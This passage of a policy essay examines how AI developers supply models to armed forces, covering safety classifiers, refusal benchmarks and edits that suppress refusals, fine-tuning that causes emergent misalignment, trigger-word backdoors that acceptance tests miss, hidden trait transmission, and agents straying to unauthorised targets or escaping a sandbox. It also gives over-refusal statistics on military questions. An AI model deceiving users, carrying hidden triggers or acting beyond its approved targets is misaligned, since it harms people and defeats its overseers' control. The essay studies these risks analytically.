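This design largely resolves a fear that Pentagon officials raised in March, that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during an operation. But the same features that prevent a supplier from sabotaging a lawful mission also prevent it from stopping a forbidden one. The tests before delivery can find faults in the model, but they can't detect a customer's later misuse of it.

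OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement for its classified work. It says it runs the safety stack (the technical safeguards around the model) in a cloud-only deployment and does not supply models without safety training. It can update the classifiers, and its cleared engineers and safety researchers take part. OpenAI claims this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If the description is accurate, OpenAI can watch for a breach and interrupt it, while Anthropic can do neither.

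But "verify" overstates what a classifier can do. A classifier might recognise an order to attack, but it would have more trouble with domestic surveillance, because a search through location records looks much the same whether the people in them are Americans or foreigners. OpenAI's post also does not specify what the classifiers look for, whether its staff can read classified prompts, or who prevails if an officer disputes a block. The whole account comes from the company, and no outsider appears to have checked it.

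OpenAI's design may also conflict with NSPM-11, the later presidential memorandum that bars companies from blocking or materially changing a system that US forces depend on unless the government approves. A supplier that updates its classifiers at its own discretion could block such a system or materially change it. Officials may decide that they approved the safety stack when they signed the contract. If they don't, OpenAI would have to give up some of the control that makes its design stronger than Anthropic's.

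### Does cloud hosting rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI reasons that its cloud-only models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon or on equipment near it. This is partly right. A missile in its last seconds cannot wait for a distant server, and an enemy can jam the link to a drone, so cloud-only deployment keeps the model out of weapons that must fight without a connection.

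Many weapons have a network connection. Suppose a group of drones sends video to a data centre, where the model compares each vehicle with a description that a commander approved an hour earlier. The model returns the coordinates of a match, and simple guidance software steers the nearest drone there to attack. Nobody approves the individual strike. Whether Directive 3000.09 treats such a system as autonomous does not depend on where the computer is. Armed forces have flown armed drones over satellite links for more than twenty years, so the transmission delay need not prevent attacks on slow or stationary targets.

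A remote model could also choose the search area and list the targets before launch. The drones could then carry out the plan using a small vision program, without any connection. The model could even write the software that the drones run. A person would have more time to check the model's work in these cases, but cloud hosting would not ensure that anyone did.

Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI says more cautiously that on edge devices there "could be a possibility" of use in autonomous lethal weapons. That does not rule out the same possibility in the cloud. OpenAI might well catch the drones in the first example, since a stream of battlefield video with requests for coordinates would be conspicuous. In that case, the classifiers and the contract would prevent the use, and the hosting would matter because it lets OpenAI run the classifiers.

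### Integrators and open weights

An integrator stands between the developer and the user, which weakens every control. The integrator's software writes many of the prompts, so the developer's classifier may receive an instruction to rank a table by its third column, with no sign that the rows represent people. The software can give the model a reassuring account of who is asking and why, which makes a refusal less likely. It can also split a job among models from different developers, so that no developer sees the whole job. If the integrator hosts the model, it also runs the classifiers, and the developer's cleared staff may never meet the unit that uses the product.

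Claude Gov reached the department through such partners. A developer that cannot see prompts has few other people to ask how the military uses its model. It can require integrators to keep its filters in place, but it will usually have to take their word that they have.

Open weights remove most of the controls. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 experts, notes that most closed models available over the internet come with built-in safety mechanisms such as content filters, whereas people who build on open models have to assemble their own. It counts full control over the safety tools as an advantage, partly because it reduces the risk from unexpected changes to a model. A defence ministry would have the same reason to like open models. But the original developer does not host the model and so cannot run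 a classifier on it, which leaves the model's trained refusals as the only safeguard included in the download.

EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for military users, adapted OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for military work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, by FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner (2026), describes the result. OpenAI's assurance about edge devices concerns the models it supplies under its agreement with the department. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a single well-equipped computer. An integrator could therefore put an OpenAI model on a weapon without OpenAI hosting anything, although the model would be weaker than OpenAI's best.

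### How often models refuse military questions

The same researchers created what they believe are the first tests of how often models refuse military questions. For the most reliable test, US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones, searched the responses for phrases typical of refusals, and had another model sort the matches. The table shows some of the results. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question, returned nothing or lacked the information.

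| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military version of gpt-oss-20b) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, edited to suppress refusals | 69.5% | 29.0% |

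The veterans chose questions likely to be refused, so the 95 per cent figure for GPT-5.2 is not its refusal rate for everything a soldier asks. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models fail. But every model got the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the large differences between developers.

The results also show which safeguards are easy to remove. Claude 4.5 Sonnet left 12.8 per cent of the questions blank. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blanks to filters around the model, which they expect a military deployment could remove relatively easily. Trained refusals were harder to remove. Adapting gpt-oss-20b to military subjects left its refusal rate almost unchanged. The company then edited the model to suppress refusals, and the share of questions it answered rose from 3 to 69.5 per cent, while its performance on other military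 tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. Trained refusals are therefore a weak barrier against a customer who holds the weights, although the edited model still refused more than a quarter of the questions.

A model that refused as often as the public GPT-5.2 would be nearly useless to the Pentagon for questions like these. OpenAI has probably loosened the version it supplies for classified work, or will come under pressure to do so. This would be compatible with its statement that it does not provide "guardrails off" models, because a model can be much less restricted than an ordinary commercial one and still have some safety training.

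*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test, in which no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions. It gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military rules, including the law of war and the rules of engagement. Refusal rates differed between the two tests mostly because the questions differed. Johns and colleagues had AI models draft theirs from official texts, then reviewed them by hand to avoid violent content, so that a crude filter would not react to keywords. One question is about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and a model can choose the correct option, which describes the rule on proportionality, without helping anyone carry out an attack.

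Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, but in *ARMOR 2025* it was among the models that refused most in nine of the twelve categories. Johns and colleagues counted any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of these refusals may have been formatting errors.

Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals. The models' average accuracy ranged from about 81 to 95 per cent, and the weaker ones often chose options that contradicted explicit rules. Removing a model's refusals would not correct such errors, and could make them more dangerous if the model then gave wrong answers to questions it had previously declined.

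### Can a developer loosen a model for one customer only?

Developers usually create a variant by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Ideally this changes only the behaviour in the examples, but an experiment first reported in 2025 suggests that it can change much more. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with an unmentioned security flaw. The fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending a hitman to someone tired of her husband.

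On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, had a similar effect.

For military variants, the control experiments are more informative than the main result. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with the requests but did not become broadly malicious. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly malicious either if the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They conclude that the apparent intent behind the training examples matters as well as their content.

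A military variant that answers more questions about weapons, or writes attack code for operators who openly ask for it, resembles these harmless controls. The risk would be greater if the training examples showed the model deceiving the person it was supposed to help. A developer preparing a model for deception operations would need to make clear in the examples that the user ordered the deception and that its target was an enemy.

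Later studies found the effect less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models on 240 prompts, collecting more than a million responses. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one run. The two that did so in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters each, and the largest models are also the ones armed forces are most likely to want. The original eight questions probably exaggerated the rate as well, since Schreiber and Goldstein note that a broader set of 48 questions had produced misaligned answers only about 6 per cent of the time.

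The two teams disagree about whether stopping training early would prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the task first and became misaligned later, so a developer could stop the training in between. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues, who followed the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, doubted that early stopping would work. Schreiber and Goldstein tested many more models, which favours their view. But they counted a model as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, which could leave a small amount undetected, and even that might be too much for a model that advises on air strikes.

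It's also hard to tell whether a developer has repaired a damaged model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, and then on sound advice. About 40 good examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against another round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of this effect disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

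Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry trying to reduce refusals could accidentally produce a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test this. The closest experiment, a control by Betley and colleagues, is more reassuring, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a real government variant. A supplier can avoid some of this uncertainty by relaxing the classifiers around a model instead of changing the model itself, but this does not remove the refusals trained into the model.

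Acceptance tests might miss a variant that went wrong. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code still refused openly harmful requests, so they would have passed a test of refusals. The team also produced models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular word. The department's tests of Claude Gov, which mimic real tasks, would find such a fault only if a tester happened to use the word.

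A loosened variant could also affect civilian models if a developer trained them on its output. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 187, the section on murder in California's penal code. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Filtering a military variant's output would therefore be a poor safeguard, and developers would do better not to train civilian models on it. Isolated networks help because the output stays inside them.

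### Should armed forces use commercial models at all?

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that insulating military systems from commercial foundation models (general-purpose models) may be necessary. They argue that most of the debate about AI and weapons concerns chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while armed forces are already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets.

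Their first reason is that developers train commercial models on vast amounts of personal data about ordinary people, which they collect from the internet or buy from brokers. The same data helps an army or an intelligence service to find and follow someone. Khlaaf and colleagues contend that no method reliably keeps it from contributing to surveillance and targeting. An enemy can use the models too, and can sometimes extract their training data just by asking questions, even if the release of weights is restricted.

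The second reason is that nobody can fully trace how a commercial model was made. Military engineers expect to know the origin of every component in a critical system. A commercial model learns from web pages that an enemy may have planted and from ratings by workers the buyer never meets. Either could introduce a hidden fault. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

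A government variant that starts from a commercially trained model still contains the personal data and any planted material from that training. Fine-tuning adds military knowledge or removes refusals, but it does not remove that content. Some companies that pitch AI to armed forces propose building variants this way, according to AI Now Institute's *Researchers sound alarm on dual use AI for defense*.

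Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only for the military would still make mistakes, and that an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract its data. They recommend that governments assess whether such models can be built without commercial sources, and whether they would be more accurate, before relying on them. Separating military models from commercial ones would not have prevented their main example of harm, the many civilian deaths in Gaza that they link to the Israeli targeting systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. As they acknowledge, none of those systems is a foundation model.

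The usual reply is that armed forces need the best models available, which are commercial. OpenAI argues that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. A ministry that trained a model from scratch on military material would have far less data than a commercial developer and would probably get a less capable model. Even EdgeRunner, which specialises in military AI, started from models by OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

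This reply is convincing for translation, programming and office work, where broad ability matters most and a person can usually correct a mistake. It is weaker for targeting, where an error can kill. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that narrower models built for a specific military task are more effective there. An army could reasonably use commercial models for the first kind of work and traceable, purpose-built systems for targeting, but it would then have to stop staff from putting targeting questions to the commercial models.

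Full insulation would let a developer keep its public safety commitments without exceptions, because it would supply nothing to armed forces. But an army with its own model would have no supplier to set red lines or run classifiers. Its conduct would depend on the law and on rules that it largely writes for itself.

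## Drawing the line by class of weapon

A developer that sells commercial models to armed forces could refuse to help any customer with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and perhaps with weapons that choose their own targets, but let armies use the model freely for logistics, intelligence or conventional operations. Existing practice already leans this way, since frontier safety frameworks concentrate on the weapons that could kill the most people, and one of the two prohibitions Anthropic kept in its military terms concerns a class of weapon.

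One advantage of this approach is that most governments have renounced chemical and biological weapons, so a supplier can refuse to help with them without denying those governments any weapon they may lawfully have. Another is that the supplier doesn't have to judge particular wars or operations.

This line is hard to draw because a language model belongs to no class of weapon. The developer can only refuse to help with particular requests, and the same help may serve opposite ends. For example, an army doctor and a poisoner both want to know how a nerve agent stops someone's breathing. Arms control negotiators faced this problem long before AI, with chemicals and uranium that also had civilian uses.

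### Chemicals: a ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list of banned substances. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is therefore legal for disinfecting drinking water but counts as a chemical weapon when put in a bomb.

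The treaty draws its line by whether a chemical is used to poison people, not by whether the user is an army, so the permitted purposes include some military ones. An army may work with toxic chemicals to protect its soldiers against them, or for any purpose that does not depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling a rocket with hydrazine.

Inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a state has, though they can't see what it intends to do with it. A few grams of sarin might be for testing gas masks, but nobody needs ten tonnes for that. To focus inspectors' work, the convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, according to a study guide by the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025). States declare their relevant plants and stocks, inspectors visit, and approved laboratories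 independently analyse samples. A state can also request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, though no state did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention limit which chemicals are subject to routine inspection, but not which are banned as weapons. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Novichoks were not added to the schedules until 2020, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

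A usage policy can easily copy the general purpose criterion by forbidding help with chemical weapons, whatever the substance. But it can't use the quantity test, because one accurate set of instructions is enough to do harm, and the developer has no quantity of chemicals from which to infer the reader's purpose.

### Nuclear material: accounts with a military exception

Nuclear safeguards depend even more on measurement. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for these agreements, sets the goal of timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to explosives or unknown purposes.

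The main method is a form of bookkeeping. Each plant contains one or more areas in which staff measure everything that enters and leaves, and inspectors verify the measurements. The figure they look for is:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80. The books should then show 520. If the measured stock is 519.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and the inspectors work out whether measurement error could explain it. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows how precise the accounts need to be. Seals and cameras help show that nobody has moved material between measurements.

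These rules exempt some military uses. The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from making nuclear explosives and requires safeguards on material in peaceful activities. A submarine's reactor is neither an explosive nor a peaceful activity. Mayhew (2023) explains in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* that the treaty therefore permits naval reactors, however enriched their fuel is.

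Paragraph 14 of the model agreement deals with this gap. A state that wants to move material into a permitted military use must inform the agency and make clear that it won't use the material for explosives in the meantime. The state and the agency then agree on when safeguards will be suspended. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no power to approve the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

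The drafters considered requiring approval from the IAEA's Board of Governors but decided against it. According to Mayhew, they argued that no member state should be able to block a use that the treaty allowed.

Paragraph 14 is a useful comparison for military exemptions in AI rules because it exempts military use but still requires a record of what the state has removed. The EU AI Act also applies again when a military system enters civilian use, but nobody has to record which systems were moved to military use.

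The exception is still untested. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* noted in November 2026 that no country had concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement, although Australia, Brazil and South Korea were in talks. South Korea plans to fuel its submarines with uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, whereas weapons typically use more than 90 per cent. Australia's case is more sensitive. A 2025 communication circulated by the IAEA objected that Australia's submarine programme with Britain and the United States would move weapon-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside safeguards.

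Submarines also spend months where no inspector can visit. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, described the technical task as making sure the uranium that leaves harbour matches what comes back. That is hard, but inspectors are at least comparing amounts.

The politics may be harder. On 18 November China's ambassador told the IAEA's board that all member states should have a say in South Korea's arrangement, in effect reopening a question the drafters thought they had settled half a century earlier. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate the arrangement, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

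### India's two lists of reactors

India never joined the NPT and has tested nuclear weapons, so inspectors could not treat its whole nuclear industry as peaceful. In 2005 it agreed with the United States to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones in return for access to foreign fuel and technology. Its 2006 plan would place 14 of the 22 power reactors then operating or under construction under IAEA safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume.

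India drew up the lists itself and could keep a reactor off the civilian list simply because the reactor stood in a complex of strategic importance, even if it did no military work. The boundary was still easy to check because reactors don't move. Inspectors knew which 14 reactors to visit and could follow the fuel through them.

Critics pointed out that imported uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Inspectors could not prevent this even if they verified that all the imported fuel stayed in civilian use. A developer with separate civilian and military models faces a similar objection, since revenue and research from one can support the other. The developer also lacks India's main advantage, because a model, unlike a reactor, has no fixed site, and anyone who holds its weights can copy them.

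### Why some boundaries are easier to check

In all three cases inspectors had something physical to weigh, sample or visit. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered a more general explanation in the journal *International Organization* in 2023. They argue that in arms control negotiations each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but neither will reveal so much that it exposes other secrets. Two features of a technology determine how hard it is to meet both conditions.

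Vaynman and Volpe call one of these features distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship's guns and armour show that it is military, but a satellite that can dock with another satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

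The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies tend to spread furthest. Inspecting a technology that performs only a few tasks reveals little else, but inspecting one that is used everywhere can expose military plans and trade secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Agreements are easiest for technologies that are distinguishable and have few uses. If a technology is hard to distinguish but has few uses, states can accept intrusive inspections. If a technology is distinguishable but widespread, they can rely on intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widespread fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where inspection would have to be close and would reveal too much.

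They tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Long-range rockets show how such a change can matter. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles but wanted inspections, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits.

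Five cases fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, and the later periods of biotechnology and space technology. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone too.

That prediction is plausible, but their data do not test it directly. They excluded technologies that can only be components or supporting tools, such as microprocessors and communications, and a language model is more like these than like a battleship. They also acknowledge that power and domestic politics affect whether states agree. Their theory concerns rival states, whereas a developer and its own government usually want to cooperate. The tension between detection and secrecy still applies when a developer sells to its government, because a developer that could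 read every military prompt would learn far more than whether the army had kept its promises.

| | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Consequence for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Hard, because a civilian plant can also produce material for bombs | Low, with few tasks at isolated sites | Inspectors can measure the material without learning much about other forces |
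| Toxic chemical | Hard, because many chemicals have peaceful uses | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Inspections are possible but must protect trade secrets |
| Language model | Very hard, because one copy can serve both uses | High in offices, increasingly so in armed forces | Close inspection would expose unrelated military and business secrets |

A language model scores badly on every component of distinguishability. Its weights are a file of numbers that looks the same whoever uses it, and civilian and military versions share most of their training. A classified network marks a deployment as governmental, but outsiders can't see what the model does there, and much of the work is routine. Converting a model from civilian to military use takes only as long as typing a new prompt. Copying weights is also harder to detect than stealing plutonium, because the original stays in place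 and nothing is missing from the inventory.

The rocket example suggests that distinguishability can improve, and developers have some influence over it. A separate government model with its own name, network and access list is easier to identify than a general subscription. But the same model can answer questions about both supply and bombing, so identifying it does not show what the customer is using it for.

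Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies like AI, states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities. The drawback is that other states may learn of a violation only after the damage is done.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A line by class of weapon works best for biological and chemical weapons, although a model that can help with them is no easier to inspect than any other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a test similar to the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The United States belongs to both treaties, and both forbid armed forces to make such weapons. A request for one would therefore be unlawful, and "any lawful use" terms would not oblige a supplier to fulfil it.

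Developers' safety thresholds reinforce these bans. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a model as a high risk if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a comparable threshold. A filter that blocks such help supports both the law and the safety framework, and restricts a military buyer very little.

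Armies develop vaccines, build detectors and treat the victims of gas attacks, all of which both treaties allow. A filter broad enough to stop a determined poisoner will block some of this work unless the developer makes exceptions for trusted users. With those exceptions, the decision to allow a request depends on who is asking and why.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention also shows the risk of relying on a legal ban alone. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect its laboratories. A developer that hosts its own model can at least refuse explicit requests for help, a safeguard the treaty lacked.

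Nuclear weapons often appear in the same lists, but their legal status differs. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States. American weapons laboratories may lawfully design and maintain warheads, and an "any lawful use" clause would on its face cover a request for help with that work. A developer with a general ban on nuclear weapons work would have to refuse its own government or exempt it.

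### The same cyber capability, restricted and sold

No treaty bans cyberweapons, though the laws of war restrict the targets and effects of cyberattacks. Offensive and defensive cyber skills are also among the hardest to separate, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both fixing it and exploiting it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, making it the first OpenAI model to receive the designation.

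OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

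OpenAI responded by restricting these skills. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts in a set of tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of testers and then for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

A military cyber unit would want much of what OpenAI restricted. Anthropic's military terms had already allowed offensive cyber operations. None of OpenAI's three red lines for the department concerns cyberattacks, and its contract permits use for all lawful purposes. But *Path to Astra* does not mention military customers, so it leaves open whether they would get the full capability. Breaking into a hardened foreign network can therefore be both the severe harm that a safety framework is meant to prevent and a service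 that a military contract allows.

OpenAI is reporting the two flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers so they can fix them. A government that found the same flaws might keep them secret for its own operations, and the United States has an official process for deciding which flaws to disclose. While a government keeps a flaw secret, every civilian who uses the software remains exposed to anyone else who finds it.

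A developer can reasonably reply that its threshold is about criminals and hostile states, and that an elected government acting under law is neither. This would justify giving a military unit answers that the public cannot get. But OpenAI lists two routes to severe harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The developer's argument does not address the second, which does not depend on the user's intentions.

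OpenAI's agents recently compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test. OpenAI later ran simulated versions of the hardest tasks with decoy targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own simulation, and OpenAI still added monitoring that can stop the model automatically. Military customers need that monitoring as much as anyone, because an agent that strays from an approved target could attack a hospital or a neutral country. A supplier could let a cyber unit make some requests that the model would normally refuse, while keeping the controls on the model's own conduct. To run those controls, the supplier would need access to the customer's network, or the customer would have to be willing to run them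 itself.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The class of autonomous weapons is itself in dispute. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The discussions start from whether a weapon can select and engage targets by itself, which is nearly the same test as in Directive 3000.09. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

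A weapon can be autonomous without AI if it picks out targets from simple sensor readings, and a drone can use AI extensively while a person flies it and makes every decision to fire. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the human role, which an observer can't photograph. A news article notes that public information does not always establish how involved people were in a particular attack.

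States disagree about how independent a weapon must be to count as autonomous. In a 2018 paper, China proposed criteria that included no human intervention during the whole operation, no way to switch the weapon off once it has started, and an ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on those criteria would restrict very little. A definition that covers any system able to select and attack a target by itself would include air defence guns already in service, so states would need to exempt those guns or set milder rules for them.

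A related dispute is over what people must be able to do. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", whereas the United States prefers the looser "judgment" of its own directive. The draft text discussed in early 2026 combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will reported that one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow for such control, as well as unpredictable ones. Others objected that the draft no longer included agreed wording on predictability, reliability and traceability.

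Proposals for a ban differ in scope as well. According to A News, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The Red Cross similarly wants to ban unpredictable systems and those that target people directly. Under either proposal, a weapon that attacks only enemy radars might remain lawful with restrictions, but it would be banned if set to attack soldiers, a change that for a software-based weapon could require only a new list of target types.

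Support for negotiations grew during 2026. At the start of a session in March, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom counted over 40 states ready to negotiate from the draft, and by the end it counted over 70. According to a United Nations record of a preparatory meeting, the chair of the expert group preparing the text said the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. But the experts had left open whether the eventual instrument would be legally binding.

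The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran into the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection would have stopped the plan.

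The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the result could be binding, non-binding or a mixture (Yeni Şafak, *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

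Both reactions are fair. The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument, while their earlier task was only to agree on its possible elements. But the states that objected to binding rules can object again in 2028, and until then a developer that wants to refuse work on autonomous weapons has no agreed international definition to put in its contracts. The definitions under discussion also cover weapons that select and attack targets, so a general-purpose model that recommends targets for a person to approve would probably fall outside them.

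## Drawing the line by use

A rule about use applies to a task regardless of the weapon involved, so it can cover a model that recommends targets. The supplier permits logistics, translation and analysis, but forbids a few named tasks. In practice, the most important of these have been mass surveillance and autonomous targeting, in which a model chooses what to attack without a person's approval.

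Much military work is easy to permit under such a rule. Pentagon staff use the department's GenAI.mil platform for jobs such as searching the US Code. The platform had over 1.2 million users by May 2026, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave to a House subcommittee.

Limits based on use are difficult to apply because armed forces build forbidden tasks out of permitted ones, such as translation and logistics. Translating an intercepted phone call can be the first step towards an air strike, and calculating how much fuel an aircraft needs can be part of choosing which aircraft should drop the bomb.

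### One target in seven steps

The Maven Smart System is the main targeting software of the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, and its main contractor is Palantir, a data company that took over after Google left in 2018. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses or recommends while a person formally decides. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its functions in enough detail to follow an imaginary target, a missile launcher parked near a village, from first sighting to attack.

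1. Collect: a satellite photographs the area and a listening station records a call. A language model can translate the call.
2. Fuse: the software puts both reports on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
3. Identify: a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the vehicle, and a language model compares it with earlier sightings and concludes that it is probably a launcher.
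4. Rank: the software places the launcher above or below other possible targets.
5. Recommend: an algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles for the attack, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. Approve: an officer accepts or rejects the proposal.
7. Strike: the order goes to a crew or a weapon, and drones film the result.

Three possible rules would treat these steps very differently.

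| Step | Any lawful use | A person approves every strike | No help with choosing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Model may act | Model may act | Depends on why the army is collecting |
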